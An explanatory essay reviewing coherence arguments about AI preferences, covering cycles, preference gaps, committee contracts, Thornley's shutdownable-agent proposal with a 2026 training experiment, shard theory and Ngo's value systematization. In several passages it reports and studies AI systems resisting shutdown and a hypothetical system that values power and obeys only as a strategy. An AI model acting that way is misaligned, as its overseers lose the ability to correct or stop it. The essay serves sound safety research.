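Suppose that reform would save the system a dollar. Because the system values an apple at both $1 and $2, one chain of swaps implies that an extra dollar makes no difference, while other chains can give the dollar any value. The system could therefore rate reform as better or worse, much as any statement follows from a contradiction in logic. The pizza diner is in a similar position. Losing a penny is bad, but it results from three trades that the diner wanted to make, and Grace asks why the diner should reform because of the penny and ignore the trades.

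This derivation assumes that indifference is transitive, which isn't true of this system. If we offer it $10 or $11, it may take the $11 every time. It will consider them equal only if it strings the swaps together and adopts the result as its own view, and nothing forces it to. The puzzle does show that preferences don't favour reform merely because they are incoherent. Whether the system reforms depends on which of its comparisons control its actions. Grace observes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent to everything, and that people seem to become more coherent over time. That is some evidence about people, but an AI system's comparisons might work quite differently.

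### Does a small inconsistency spread?

An inconsistency can be confined to some of a system's preferences. The system with the land and factories has cyclic preferences among hospitals, forest and telescopes, but suppose it prefers all three to a toxic waste dump. It can follow its preferences round the cycle forever without concluding that the dump is better than a hospital.

Money can break this containment. Suppose the system would pay $1 million to replace hospitals with telescopes, another million to replace the telescopes with forest, and a third to get the hospitals back. Chained together, these preferences rank hospitals with $3 million less above the original hospitals, and after a hundred laps they rank hospitals with $300 million less above the originals too. If the system would also prefer the dump with an extra $300 million to hospitals, then the dump ranks above hospitals with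 $300 million less, and therefore above the original hospitals. But if the system wouldn't accept the dump for any amount of money, the dump stays at the bottom.

A system with a limited inconsistency could therefore have an unambiguous reason to repair itself if the inconsistency made it lose something outside its preference cycles. But those are the things it is least likely to lose. Suppose its preferences cycle among hospitals, forest and telescopes, and it would never give up a rare species of beetle for any of them. It will then refuse to clear the beetle's habitat whenever it foresees the harm, so the cycle could make it lose the beetle only by accident.

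### Preferences about preferences

A system might escape the puzzle if it also has a second-order preference, meaning a preference about its own preferences, such as that they not work against each other. Suppose a prize-winner can have five lovely plates, the same five plates plus ten ugly ones, or five ordinary plates. They might prefer the fifteen plates to the five lovely ones because they get more plates, the five ordinary plates to the fifteen because the average quality is higher, and the lovely plates to the ordinary ones for the same reason. Someone who charged 25 cents per switch could take 75 cents from them over three switches. The prize-winner would probably then notice that they had the same plates as at the start and less money. After that, they might make a habit of looking for other conflicts among their preferences.

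This is a plausible account of how people become more coherent, but it assumes that the preference for more money takes priority over the preferences about plates. A system could instead prioritize its cyclic preferences and stop minding the payments. Carlsmith sees a similar problem with relying on a basic preference for consistency. That preference would be only one value among many, and it's unclear why an agent should satisfy it by giving up something it cares about more. A strong enough preference for consistency would give a system reason to repair itself, but a system doesn't acquire that preference just by being inconsistent.

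A separate planner might also help if it considered a whole series of trades and compared only what the system has at the start with what it has at the end. It would reject any loop of trades that returned the same plates and less money. This works because the planner is already coherent about plates and money and controls the rest of the system. A planner that added up how much the system liked each trade would approve the loop. A planner that can reject the loop has less reason to change the preferences that caused it.

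### The price of repair

Carlsmith, who discussed these questions with Grace, argues that even a system that notices the problem would have to give up something it cares about to repair itself. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and pays a dollar to trade all the way around the cycle. To stop at any point, it would have had to act against one of these preferences, and it may care about each of them more than about a dollar.

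Carlsmith thinks a preference for A over B may settle only the choice between A and B. In his view, the argument that all of the agent's preferences would do better under a consistent compromise assumes more than this. It treats the preference as a small agent inside the system that wants as much A as possible and would bargain for it.

Bales gives a concrete example of what repair could cost. Suppose an AI system with this cycle trains a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A when it has C, but the original system prefers C, so it would see this as paying to make things worse. The same is true if the system changes itself instead of training a successor. (Bales assumes that the system cares about the outcomes themselves and not about which agent gets them.)

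Carlsmith also finds it odd to say that an agent with cyclic preferences has an incentive to become coherent. The agent can't get more utility from the change, because it would have to be coherent already to have a utility function. Carlsmith is mainly interested in how people should reason about ethics, but a footnote applies the point to AI. If the case for reform looks weak from the system's own point of view, we have less reason to predict that the system will reform itself. Carlsmith guesses that the strongest arguments for expecting coherent AI will involve outside forces such as training and commercial incentives, but notes that these arguments are also weaker if they assume that a system can gain power by becoming coherent without giving anything up.

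That seems mostly right, but a system may also run into trouble that doesn't involve losing money. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One coin flip gives them an apple or a pear, and another gives them an orange or some grapes. If we match the apple with the orange and the pear with the grapes, the first flip has the better prize in each pair. If we match the apple with the grapes and the pear with the orange, the second flip does. Suppose a system always picks one gamble over another when its prizes are better in such a matching and equally likely. It would have to pick each flip over the other, which is impossible, so it needs to change something. But it could drop its rule about gambles and keep its cyclic preferences.

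### Repairs that fail

Even a system that wants to become coherent may go about it badly. An example in Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) starts with these preferences:

apples ≻ bananas = oranges ≻ pears ≻ apples

The system prefers oranges to pears. But it also prefers pears to apples, and apples to bananas, which it ranks equal to oranges, so it sometimes treats pears as better than oranges. It notices this conflict and decides to value the two equally:

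apples ≻ bananas = oranges = pears ≻ apples

This is still a cycle, since apples rank above pears by one route and below them by the other. The system would have done better to change its mind completely and prefer pears to oranges, which gives the consistent ranking pears ≻ apples ≻ bananas = oranges.

Grace describes the new preferences as exactly as incoherent as the old ones, but they may cost the system less. Suppose it pays a penny for each swap to something it prefers, and swaps for free between things it values equally. A full cycle of swaps used to cost three pennies and now costs two. If a second repair makes it value pears and apples equally, a cycle costs one penny. If a third does the same for apples and bananas, the system is coherent and loses nothing, but it no longer prefers any fruit to another. A system that measured its progress by its losses would count every step as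 an improvement.

Grace thinks failed repairs like the one with oranges and pears are probably rarer than successful ones, but isn't sure. The broader worry is that an incoherent system has to judge improvements using its existing way of thinking, so it might make many changes that each seem sensible and never get closer to maximising a utility function that makes much sense.

### A system that never starts

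Some useful systems may have no tendency to repair themselves. Grace imagines one made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", which specify how every part of the system should move in each situation. It could reliably tidy a house or run someone's social media account. But it wouldn't look for strange new ways to tidy the house, and it might not tidy an unfamiliar house at all. Grace sees "zero pressure" for it to become more coherent, unless some of its rules happen to lead it to think about changing itself.

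The system can work properly and still not meet the AI Impacts conditions. It has no process for detecting conflicts between its rules, and nothing in it treats wasted effort as a loss. Pressure to change could still come from outside the system. Its makers could improve it, and if they kept copying the versions that tidied best, competition between versions might favour those that pursue tidiness more flexibly.

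Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that AI systems could do something like driving a car without becoming dangerous. But they argue that people will also want AI to do things that all of humanity currently can't, and that a system that reliably achieves such a goal almost has to find new and strange ways to do so. This is a good objection to the idea that if-then rules would be enough for every job. Their argument doesn't address coherence, though, or show that the more capable systems would repair themselves. A system that can search for new ways to cure a disease could presumably also search for changes to its own preferences, but it would still need a reason to make them.

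### From weak goals to strong ones

In response to Grace's 2021 article, Shah clarified that he had been disputing the step from intelligence to goals. He agreed that coherence arguments apply to a system if we assume it cares about fairly simple things. But he doubted that this assumption would be true of, for example, a superintelligent expert system (a program that applies stored specialist knowledge).

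Grace then distinguished between weakly and strongly having goals. A system weakly has goals if it has some sort of drive towards something, at least sometimes. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, which for Grace means maximising expected utility. In this version of the argument, superintelligent machines will weakly have goals, anything that weakly has goals has a reason to reform itself, and so there will be superintelligent machines that strongly have goals. Shah agreed that the step from weak goals to strong ones makes sense, but thought the step from intelligence to weak goals was shakier.

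Grace expects a reformed system to resemble the original with fewer conflicts. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting something unrelated, such as to ride a dolphin. Reform should also make the system more effective. A company that replaces its chief executive every few weeks with someone who has different priorities will waste effort starting and cancelling projects, even if no executive tries to undermine the others.

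Neither Grace nor Shah claims to know how strong the pressure to become coherent is. It probably doesn't exist for a system with no goals. It might become substantial as soon as a system has any goals, or it might stay weak until the system is very close to maximising expected utility. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still haven't, which suggests the pressure on them is weak. Grace adds that computers have quickly managed other things that took humans that long, so the comparison may not tell us much about AI.

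Ngo objects that we don't know what it would mean for a real system to maximise expected utility. Grace says that a system's actual internal preferences are what matter, but suggests identifying them by looking for whatever tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo points out that this defines preferences by behaviour again, so Shah's original objection applies again.

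Ngo compares utility to health points in video games. A character dies when their health points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about when it's good to have more. But it isn't clear what it would mean for a real person to have more health points, even though damage does kill people. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a health-point system would be a big advance if it helped doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said that doctors would do badly if they tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, because they would learn nothing about cells or tissues from the number. Ngo thinks people make a similar mistake when they use utilities to think about AI design, because they leave out the concepts, instincts and desires that produce an AI's behaviour.

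Ngo's objection seems strong against any general law that systems with weak goals will develop strong ones. It is weaker for a system like the gym assistant, if its designers can find the weights it uses in each comparison and say which would have to change. If nobody can identify such weights in a system, it's hard to say what repairing its preferences would involve, and so hard to predict whether the system would do it.

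## Would a system with gaps in its preferences fill them?

A system has to give up a preference to remove a cycle, but it can fill a gap without giving up any, so filling gaps looks easier. It isn't obvious what the system would gain, though, because it can avoid losing anything through its gaps if it keeps track of the options it has turned down. The best-known argument that it would gain something treats the system as a committee.

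### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth argued that any system with incomplete preferences that can't be exploited can be modelled as a committee. Every member has complete preferences, and the system makes a trade only if all of them prefer it. He first used this picture to think about financial markets, where each trader may have a utility function but trades happen only when everyone involved agrees. Nobody can exploit such a market, yet it has no single ranking of its own, because where it ends up depends on where it started. A gap in the system's preferences is a pair of options that the members rank in opposite ways. For the system choosing between a hospital and a library, one member might favour hospitals and another libraries, while both prefer a hospital with 100 beds to one with 99.

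The AI safety researcher Nate Soares later persuaded Wentworth that this picture leaves out contracts, in a conversation Soares recounts in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth and Lorell then set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which they describe as an intuitive presentation, not a rigorous one. They argue that the members would do better, by their own preferences, if they agreed in advance to give up some of their vetoes, and that the committee would then act on a single ranking.

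### The pizza contract

Their example is a committee of two, John and David, who have to share a pizza. Their utilities are:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both like sausage best and cheese least, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They disagree about anchovy, which David ranks above pepperoni and John ranks below mushroom. They get three chances to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and either of them can veto a swap. John vetoes swapping pepperoni or mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for either of them, so the committee has a gap between anchovy and pepperoni and another between anchovy and mushroom.

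Suppose they start with cheese, and two series of offers are equally likely. In one, they are offered mushroom and then anchovy. In the other, they are offered anchovy and then pepperoni. With their vetoes, they end up with mushroom in the first case and anchovy in the second. Now suppose they sign a contract before any offers arrive. John agrees to let mushroom go for anchovy, and David agrees to let anchovy go for pepperoni. They then end up with anchovy in the first case and pepperoni in the second. Anchovy is exactly as likely as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom, which they both wanted. The committee now has a complete ranking:

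sausage ≻ pepperoni ≻ anchovy ≻ mushroom ≻ cheese

This worked because the two promises applied equally often. If chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni were much more common than chances to swap mushroom for anchovy, David would lose a lot of anchovy and get little back. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. When John and David sign it, a random draw determines whether each of them gives up the veto, and they choose the probabilities so that anchovy stays as likely as before.

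We can work out these probabilities in a simple case. Suppose John and David start with cheese, and each of the three offers is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. There are 125 equally likely series of offers, and this is how many of them end with each topping:

| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Both give way | John gives way, David does with probability 7/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
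| Cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Anchovy | 21 | 19 | 21 |
| Pepperoni | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sausage | 61 | 61 | 61 |

If both give way, anchovy falls from 21 cases to 19. If only John gives way, it rises to 28. David should therefore give way with probability 7/9, which keeps the average at 21. The contract's only remaining effect is to turn six cases of mushroom into six cases of pepperoni. Pepperoni is worth one more than mushroom to each of them, so they gain equally.

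Probabilities like these can usually be found in the same way. Anchovy becomes steadily more common as John becomes more likely to give way, and steadily rarer as David does. If anchovy is too rare when both are certain to give way, lowering David's probability far enough will return it to its original level. If anchovy is too common, lowering John's probability far enough will do the same.

### From pizza to a general claim

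Wentworth and Lorell call a system's preferences strongly incomplete if, for some states A, B and C, the system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. This is the same pattern as a preferential gap, since improving A to B still leaves the system with no preference between that option and C.

They claim that a system with strongly incomplete preferences can always fill its gaps, perhaps at random, in a way that shifts some probability from a state it likes less to one it likes more. They also claim that a system whose preferences aren't strongly incomplete already maximises a utility function. To see why, suppose it has no preference between X and Y but prefers Z to X. It must have some preference between Z and Y, or its preferences would be strongly incomplete. It can't prefer Y to Z, because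 it would then also have to prefer Y to X. So it prefers Z to Y. Two states that it doesn't rank against each other therefore compare the same way with every other state, and we can give them the same utility.

If both claims are true, strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. A system that has them could always do better by committing to a fuller ranking, and it would stop only when it had become a utility maximiser. In the pizza example, there is a 2/9 chance that David keeps the veto. Pepperoni and anchovy then remain unranked, but both now rank above mushroom, so they can have the same utility and the committee has nothing more to gain from a contract. The committee's final preferences therefore depend partly on a random draw. Wentworth and Lorell don't establish which ranking a system with many gaps would end up with, and they treat that as a bargaining problem between its members.

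The claim that there is always something to gain seems too strong. Suppose John and David start with anchovy instead of cheese. They will keep it unless someone offers them sausage, so they will never hold a mushroom pizza, and John's promise to give up mushroom wouldn't benefit David. No contract can help them both, even though their preferences haven't changed. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged in a comment that their argument doesn't cover cases where one of the states has no chance of occurring.

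They also discuss some limits in the essay itself:

- **Short-sighted trading.** John and David never accept a pizza they like less in the hope of swapping it for a better one later, yet they sign a contract entirely for the sake of later trades. This would make sense if a designer, or a training process, adjusted the preferences of a short-sighted system in advance. Otherwise, the argument should use the value of each pizza as a means to later trades, as well as the pleasure of eating it.
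- **Changing information.** If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizza for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is worth having. It becomes less valuable as time runs out, or if there turn out to be fewer vegetarians than expected. A contract would have to be a policy for responding to such changes, since a fixed ranking of toppings would go out of date.
- **Differing beliefs.** If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. They might get round this with bets or insurance, but the argument doesn't show that they can.

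A commenter on the essay pointed out that a randomised contract can still make the system miss opportunities. Suppose the only trades on offer are from A to C, which arrives once on average, and from C to B, which arrives three times on average. To keep C as common as before, the commenter reckoned, the system should always accept the trade from A to C but accept each trade from C to B with probability 1/3. Now suppose each trade arrives once, in that order. Accepting both would take the system from A to B, a certain improvement, but two times out of three it will stay at C. The reply was that the argument requires only a contract that improves on the existing preferences, not the best possible one, because any such contract shows that keeping those preferences is a dominated strategy.

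Contracts can also be expensive to write and enforce. Another commenter cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that rational traders with private information can't always complete trades that would benefit them both. Real markets give some reason to take these obstacles seriously. Wentworth and Lorell say most economists deny that a typical market acts like a single utility maximiser. If nothing stopped the contract argument from applying to such markets, they would contain unclaimed gains, and anyone who arranged the missing contracts could charge for it. The essay presents the missing contracts as a business opportunity, but their absence could equally be evidence that they cost more than they are worth. A single AI system might face fewer obstacles, since its "members" share the same information unless its parts really do work separately.

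### Does the gain depend on the veto?

Thornley replies that the argument depends on one particular rule for making choices. John and David keep what they have unless both prefer the alternative, and this rule makes them refuse swaps that would do no harm. A system with a gap between two options doesn't have to follow this rule. It can choose either option, so it could trade mushroom for anchovy and later trade anchovy for pepperoni, without ever ranking anchovy against the other two.

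Wentworth suspected that Thornley's counterexamples worked because they involved very few possible trades, and that the problem would return in a larger world. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) responds with a general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and proofs that hold however many choices the agent faces. The rule builds on a test for choosing from a single set of options, proposed in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The test discards every option that is worse than another, and then any option that is exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen applies this test to whole plans, so at each point the agent discards any plan still open to it that fails. The agent also remembers earlier comparisons and discards any plan that was worse than another plan available at the time. It may then follow any plan that is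 left.

Suppose the system has a gap between a library and a hospital of either size, and faces this decision:

- Go up: build a 99-bed hospital.
- Go down, and then choose:
  - build a 100-bed hospital, or
  - build a library.

Of the three plans, going up is worse than going down and building the 100-bed hospital, so the rule discards it. The system has no preference between the other two, so it goes down and may then build either. It never needs to decide whether a hospital is better than a library. The memory matters when the system gives something up. In that case, it has the same effect as Thornley's policy of never taking an option worse than one already turned down.

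Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proofs cover agents that reconsider their plans as they go, agents that reason backwards from their last choice, and cases where the results of actions are uncertain. If the proofs are right, an agent can avoid dominated choices without maximising a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also concludes from Thornley's and Petersen's work that a rational agent need not be representable as maximising expected utility.

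### Do the gaps survive in practice?

An agent might follow Petersen's rule and still come to behave as if it had filled its gaps. Each choice it makes rules out some later ones, so after enough choices it might have no freedom left. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that its extent depends on what the agent knows about its future choices.

Petersen argues that there is no trammelling if the agent knows all the choices it might face. Take a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat it, but this doesn't mean it has come to prefer hay to water. It picked a plan arbitrarily and is now carrying it out. This part of the case is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

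Petersen has formal results about agents that discover choices they had never thought of. Such an agent keeps all the freedom it had at the start if the new choices lead only to outcomes that were already available, but it can lose some if they lead to new outcomes. Suppose an agent had to choose between a 100-bed hospital and a library, and chose the library. It then gets an unexpected chance to swap the library for a 99-bed hospital. It has no preference between these two, but it must keep the library because it could have had the 100-bed hospital. Anyone who saw it make this choice repeatedly would think it preferred libraries.

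Petersen derives a limit on how far this can go by dividing outcomes into comparability classes. The agent can compare two outcomes if and only if they belong to the same class. In the simplest version of the example, all hospitals form one class and all libraries another. However many choices the agent faces, its choice between the best outcomes of the different classes remains arbitrary. At least two outcomes therefore remain freely choosable with two classes, and at least ten with ten classes. Petersen assumes that chance plays no part in the newly discovered choices, but suspects that dropping this assumption would make little difference.

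The guarantee covers only the gap between the best hospital and the best library, not gaps between inferior ones, and it applies only if the classes are completely separate. In most ordinary cases they aren't. Someone who can't choose between a 100-bed hospital and a library might easily prefer a 1,000-bed hospital to the library. The large hospital is then comparable with both the small hospital and the library, so the outcomes don't divide into separate classes. Petersen concludes that the gaps won't all be filled, and that the useful question is whether they disappear in ways that matter.

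### Filling the gaps at the first step

Wentworth, commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, objected that Petersen had moved the trammelling to the beginning instead of preventing it. On this reading, the agent picks one of several acceptable plans when it starts, and from then on it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Nobody could predict which preferences these would be, but Wentworth doesn't see why that should matter to people affected by what the agent does.

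The pizza example supports this objection. Petersen's rule wouldn't let the committee keep its vetoes, because the randomised contract raises the average utility of both members from about 3.02 to 3.07. But the contract is also one of the best plans for a single agent whose utility is twice David's plus John's. This agent values cheese at 0, mushroom at 4, pepperoni and anchovy at 7 each, and sausage at 12. More generally, if the committee can randomise, every plan that can't be improved for one member without hurting the other maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. So when a system foresees a whole decision problem and avoids dominated plans, an observer can't tell from its behaviour in that problem whether it has filled its gaps.

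Petersen replies that preferences are supposed to help us predict what an agent will do in other situations too. Suppose an agent prefers A⁺ to A, and B⁺ to B, but has gaps between every A option and every B option. If it can have A, A⁺ or B, it will choose either A⁺ or B. An observer who assumed complete preferences could explain this by saying that the agent values A⁺ and B equally. But the observer would then predict that the agent always chooses B⁺ when the options are A⁺, B and B⁺. That would be wrong, because the agent might choose A⁺.

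Both points seem right. A system that planned its entire future at the start, including its response to every possible surprise, would act on one set of weights forever, and its gaps would make no difference after the first step. Real systems can't plan that thoroughly, so they keep meeting options they hadn't considered, and a system with gaps can settle these in a way that no single ranking would have predicted. How quickly its behaviour comes to look complete depends on how far ahead it plans and how much it treats as one decision. More capable planners therefore have a stronger tendency to act as if their preferences were complete, even if they never change those preferences.

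Another commenter argued that Petersen's rule doesn't help much, because anyone who can build a powerful agent that follows it could build an equally powerful one with complete preferences. The complete agent would often be simpler and more natural, since it wouldn't need a special rule or a memory of what it had turned down. This is a good reason to expect complete agents from designers who don't care about gaps, and perhaps from a system that finds its own record-keeping burdensome. But a system wouldn't necessarily prefer the simpler design. It would have to choose a ranking of hospitals against libraries, and nothing in its current preferences favors one ranking over another.

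The contract argument seems strongest for a system that actually contains separate decision-makers with vetoes. It is much weaker for a single planner that can switch freely between options it doesn't rank. That planner may have practical reasons to fill the gaps in its preferences, but it can avoid dominated plans without doing so.

### Gaps that make shutdown acceptable

Thornley proposes training AI systems to have no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown. If such a system filled this gap in its preferences, it could come to prefer a later shutdown and start resisting an earlier one.

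Thornley (2025) gives the current version of the proposal in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. "POST" stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is one possible course of the system's operation, from start to shutdown.

A system that only wants paperclips shows how this is meant to work. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of being shut down early, after making 1 paperclip, and a 10% chance of running for longer and making 3. Resisting swaps these probabilities, but the effort means it makes one fewer paperclip in each case, either 0 or 2. Allowing shutdown gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips and resisting gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so a system that maximises the expected number of paperclips will resist. A system with Thornley's gap compares the results separately for each length of time it might run. Resisting gives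 it fewer paperclips at both lengths, and its only other effect is to shift probability between lengths that the system doesn't rank, so the system allows shutdown.

For a preference gap to keep a system from resisting shutdown, two other conditions must hold. The system must be unwilling to give up resources to shift probability between options it doesn't rank, which Thornley expects of any competent agent. Resisting must also use resources that the system could have put toward its goals. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, but a system could still block a shutdown button by accident if the best site for its paperclip factory was on top of the button.

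Thornley argues that money pumps give a system no reason to fill the gap, provided the system can make a plan and stick to it. Petersen's guarantee also covers this gap, because no improvement to a long trajectory, however large, makes the system prefer it to a short one. Wentworth still worries that parts of the system could make a contract with each other. He models the system as two members, one concerned with what happens if the shutdown button is pressed and the other with what happens if it isn't. They might agree that the system should sometimes cause the button to be pressed and sometimes prevent it, depending on which of them has more to gain. Petersen accepts that such collusion is a major problem if the system consists of subagents, but denies that a single agent with gaps has to work that way. He adds that his rule alone wouldn't make an agent accept shutdown, which would also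 depend largely on Thornley's other conditions.

Thornley's latest paper with colleagues, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026), tests whether developers can train such a gap into AI models. The team trained four language models with a reward that shrinks each time a model repeats its choice of trajectory length. When the models could simply choose a length, they chose fairly randomly, scoring between 0.65 and 0.88 on a measure where perfectly even choice would score about 0.90. Models with ordinary training scored at most 0.06.

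A harder test, which Cullen and colleagues revised in October 2026, resembled the paperclip example. A model could accept a lower score at each possible shutdown time in return for a better chance of running longer. Models with ordinary training did this in 86% to 98% of their answers, and those trained to have the gap did it in 66% to 93%. When running longer would raise the expected score only slightly, the ranges were 71% to 93% for ordinary training and 45% to 73% for training to have the gap. The second kind of training clearly made the behavior less common, but most of these models still usually accepted a lower score to influence shutdown. The models answered one question at a time and could not change their own preferences, so the experiment tests whether training can create the gap, not whether a system would keep it.

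A system that kept the gap in its own preferences might still build successors without one. Thornley acknowledges this risk but points out that the easiest way for an AI system to make another agent is to copy itself, and a copy would have the same gap. To make an equally capable agent that resisted shutdown, the system would probably have to train one, and it might fail to instill the preferences it intended. This difficulty gives some protection while training is unreliable, but less as systems get better at training other systems.

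## Do learned values grow into a single goal?

So far, the system with the land and factories has had fixed preferences with a cycle or a gap. A system that learns from experience may instead have preferences that depend on where it is and what has just happened, and that change with new experiences. It could still become a coherent agent if its values merged over time, or if a few of them came to outweigh the rest.

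### How rewards create values

In 2022 the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how people come to value things. CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, summarised the theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), which gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the person's brain, which then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and similar thoughts become more likely in similar situations. Eventually the person has a friendship "shard", a learned, malleable value that affects their decisions strongly when friends are around and hardly at all when they are filling in a tax return.

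*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same account to AI systems that learn from rewards. Suppose trainers rewarded our system for building clinics when it worked in cities, and for planting woods when it worked in the countryside. In the city, it now values a clinic three times as much as a wood, so it gives up two woods to get one more clinic. In the countryside, it values a wood three times as much as a clinic, so it gives up two clinics to get one more wood. It ends up with one fewer clinic and one fewer wood than it started with. This is a loss by the weights it uses in either place, even though its preferences satisfy all four axioms in each.

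Shard theory may exaggerate how separate learned values are. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience, using the example of a baby who enjoys juice and learns to grab the pouch and later to look for it. The theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning. But the theory doesn't cover top-down influences, which may make learning in the brain less local. For example, a child who comes to believe that juice rots teeth might want less of it everywhere at once, without a bad experience in each place.

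A more radical view is that there are no stored preferences to merge. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), people construct their preferences as they go, by completing patterns from their memories, their social setting and their sense of who they are. Someone who prefers rock music at one time and electronic music later hasn't made a mistake, and nobody should expect one fixed ranking to explain both choices. If an AI system worked like this, it would have to change its memories, or the process that turns them into choices, to become coherent, because editing a list of weights wouldn't be enough.

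On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), Pope and the host discussed whether superhuman AI will be a ruthless, coherent optimiser or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". A system could also start as a mishmash and become a coherent optimiser.

### From several values to one

Richard Ngo describes one way learned values could grow into a single goal in *Value systematization* (2023). In value systematization, an agent learns to treat its old values as special cases of simpler values with a broader scope. Physicists did something similar when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, which is broader and gives clear answers where the older theory didn't. Ngo's clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and comes to care mainly about maximising welfare.

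Two pressures shape the process, one towards simplicity and the other towards preserving existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism. Utilitarians care far more about simplicity, so they accept many conclusions that other people find appalling. Someone who extends their concern from their family to strangers gives up much less of what they already value. The drive towards simplicity seems stronger in some areas than in others, since people rarely feel any urge to systematise their taste in food.

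One of Ngo's AI examples starts with a system that has learned to value curiosity, access to more tools, and stockpiling resources, because each helped it earn rewards in training. A research assistant with these values might read around its topic, ask for software it might need, and save up spare computing time. Ngo's system has also learned to value obedience and honesty. Ngo expects a system at this stage to behave acceptably, since trying to seize power would conflict with many of its values.

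The system then finds that a single idea, gaining power over the world, covers the first three values. This idea is simpler than three separate values, and it settles questions they left open, such as whether to acquire tools that have no use yet. If the system comes to value power for its own sake, its ambitions extend beyond the research project. It may then obey only as a strategy, while people can still take its tools away. Its behaviour might not change much at first, because the same obedient actions now serve a different goal.

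An AI system might systematise its values only when it meets a situation unlike its training. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. Not all of Ngo's examples end badly, though. A system that values obedience and human morality might combine them into the goal of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

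Ngo suggests that training could supply both pressures. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, changes a network in small steps, which tends to preserve what is already there. It also tends to favour simple solutions. In grokking, a network that seems to have stopped improving suddenly gets much better at handling new cases after a lot more training. The standard explanation is that it has found a simpler solution. Ngo summarizes value systematization as "grokking values". A system might also take part deliberately, by working out which new values would best sum up its current ones and trying to get training to reinforce them. Ngo agrees that all this is very speculative.

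### When values get narrower

Ngo also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become more specific. Suppose a system values acquiring resources in general, and its developers then train it in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money now earns as much reward as wanting resources. If wanting money is simpler for the network to represent, the broader value may gradually disappear.

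Merging values and dropping them can work together. If a system has ten values and nine of them merge into one, the tenth goes from a tenth of the list to half of it. Dropping it would now simplify the system a lot, whereas before the merger it would have made little difference. The system would then have a single value, but partly because it dropped one of its original values.

Concretization may also make some dangerous goals less likely to last. Suppose a system behaves well only to gain power later. Unlike a system that just values good behaviour, it has to maintain an extra goal that hardly ever affects what it does. Training might remove that goal because the system would earn the same rewards without it.

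Ngo doubts that systematization would go as far as some writers on AI risk imagine, to a system that wants only to fill the universe with tiny molecular shapes. The system's earlier versions would find that goal alien and undesirable, so even moderate conservatism would stop them from adopting it. Ngo expects early general-purpose AI systems to be more conservative than people, because brains have tighter limits on size and data and so probably need simplicity more. Even a system that cared enormously about simplicity might not choose molecular shapes, because a goal's simplicity depends on the concepts the system already uses to understand the world. "Maximise power" or "maximise human flourishing" may be fairly simple in those terms.

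### Why would three values give way to one?

A commenter on Ngo's essay objected that a system that values X, Y and Z has no reason to start valuing W instead, even if W summarises all three. It could use W as a shortcut when it needs to decide quickly, and check now and then that the shortcut still serves X, Y and Z. Suppose an agent loves Alice and Bob and has influence over world politics. It might try to improve the whole economy because that helps them both, and still care about nobody else. On this view, people who drift from loving particular individuals to loving humanity have forgotten why they were helping humanity.

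Ngo replies that the commenter is treating X, Y and Z as clearer than they are. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed up with their religious beliefs, that organisms suited their surroundings. Evolutionary theory explained this and also changed the idea itself. Similarly, someone with rules against lying and causing harm may have no way to decide what to do when the rules conflict, and no clear view of what counts as a lie. If they keep the rules exactly as they are, they keep these gaps too. Ngo thinks a very capable mind would probably have ways to notice and correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense.

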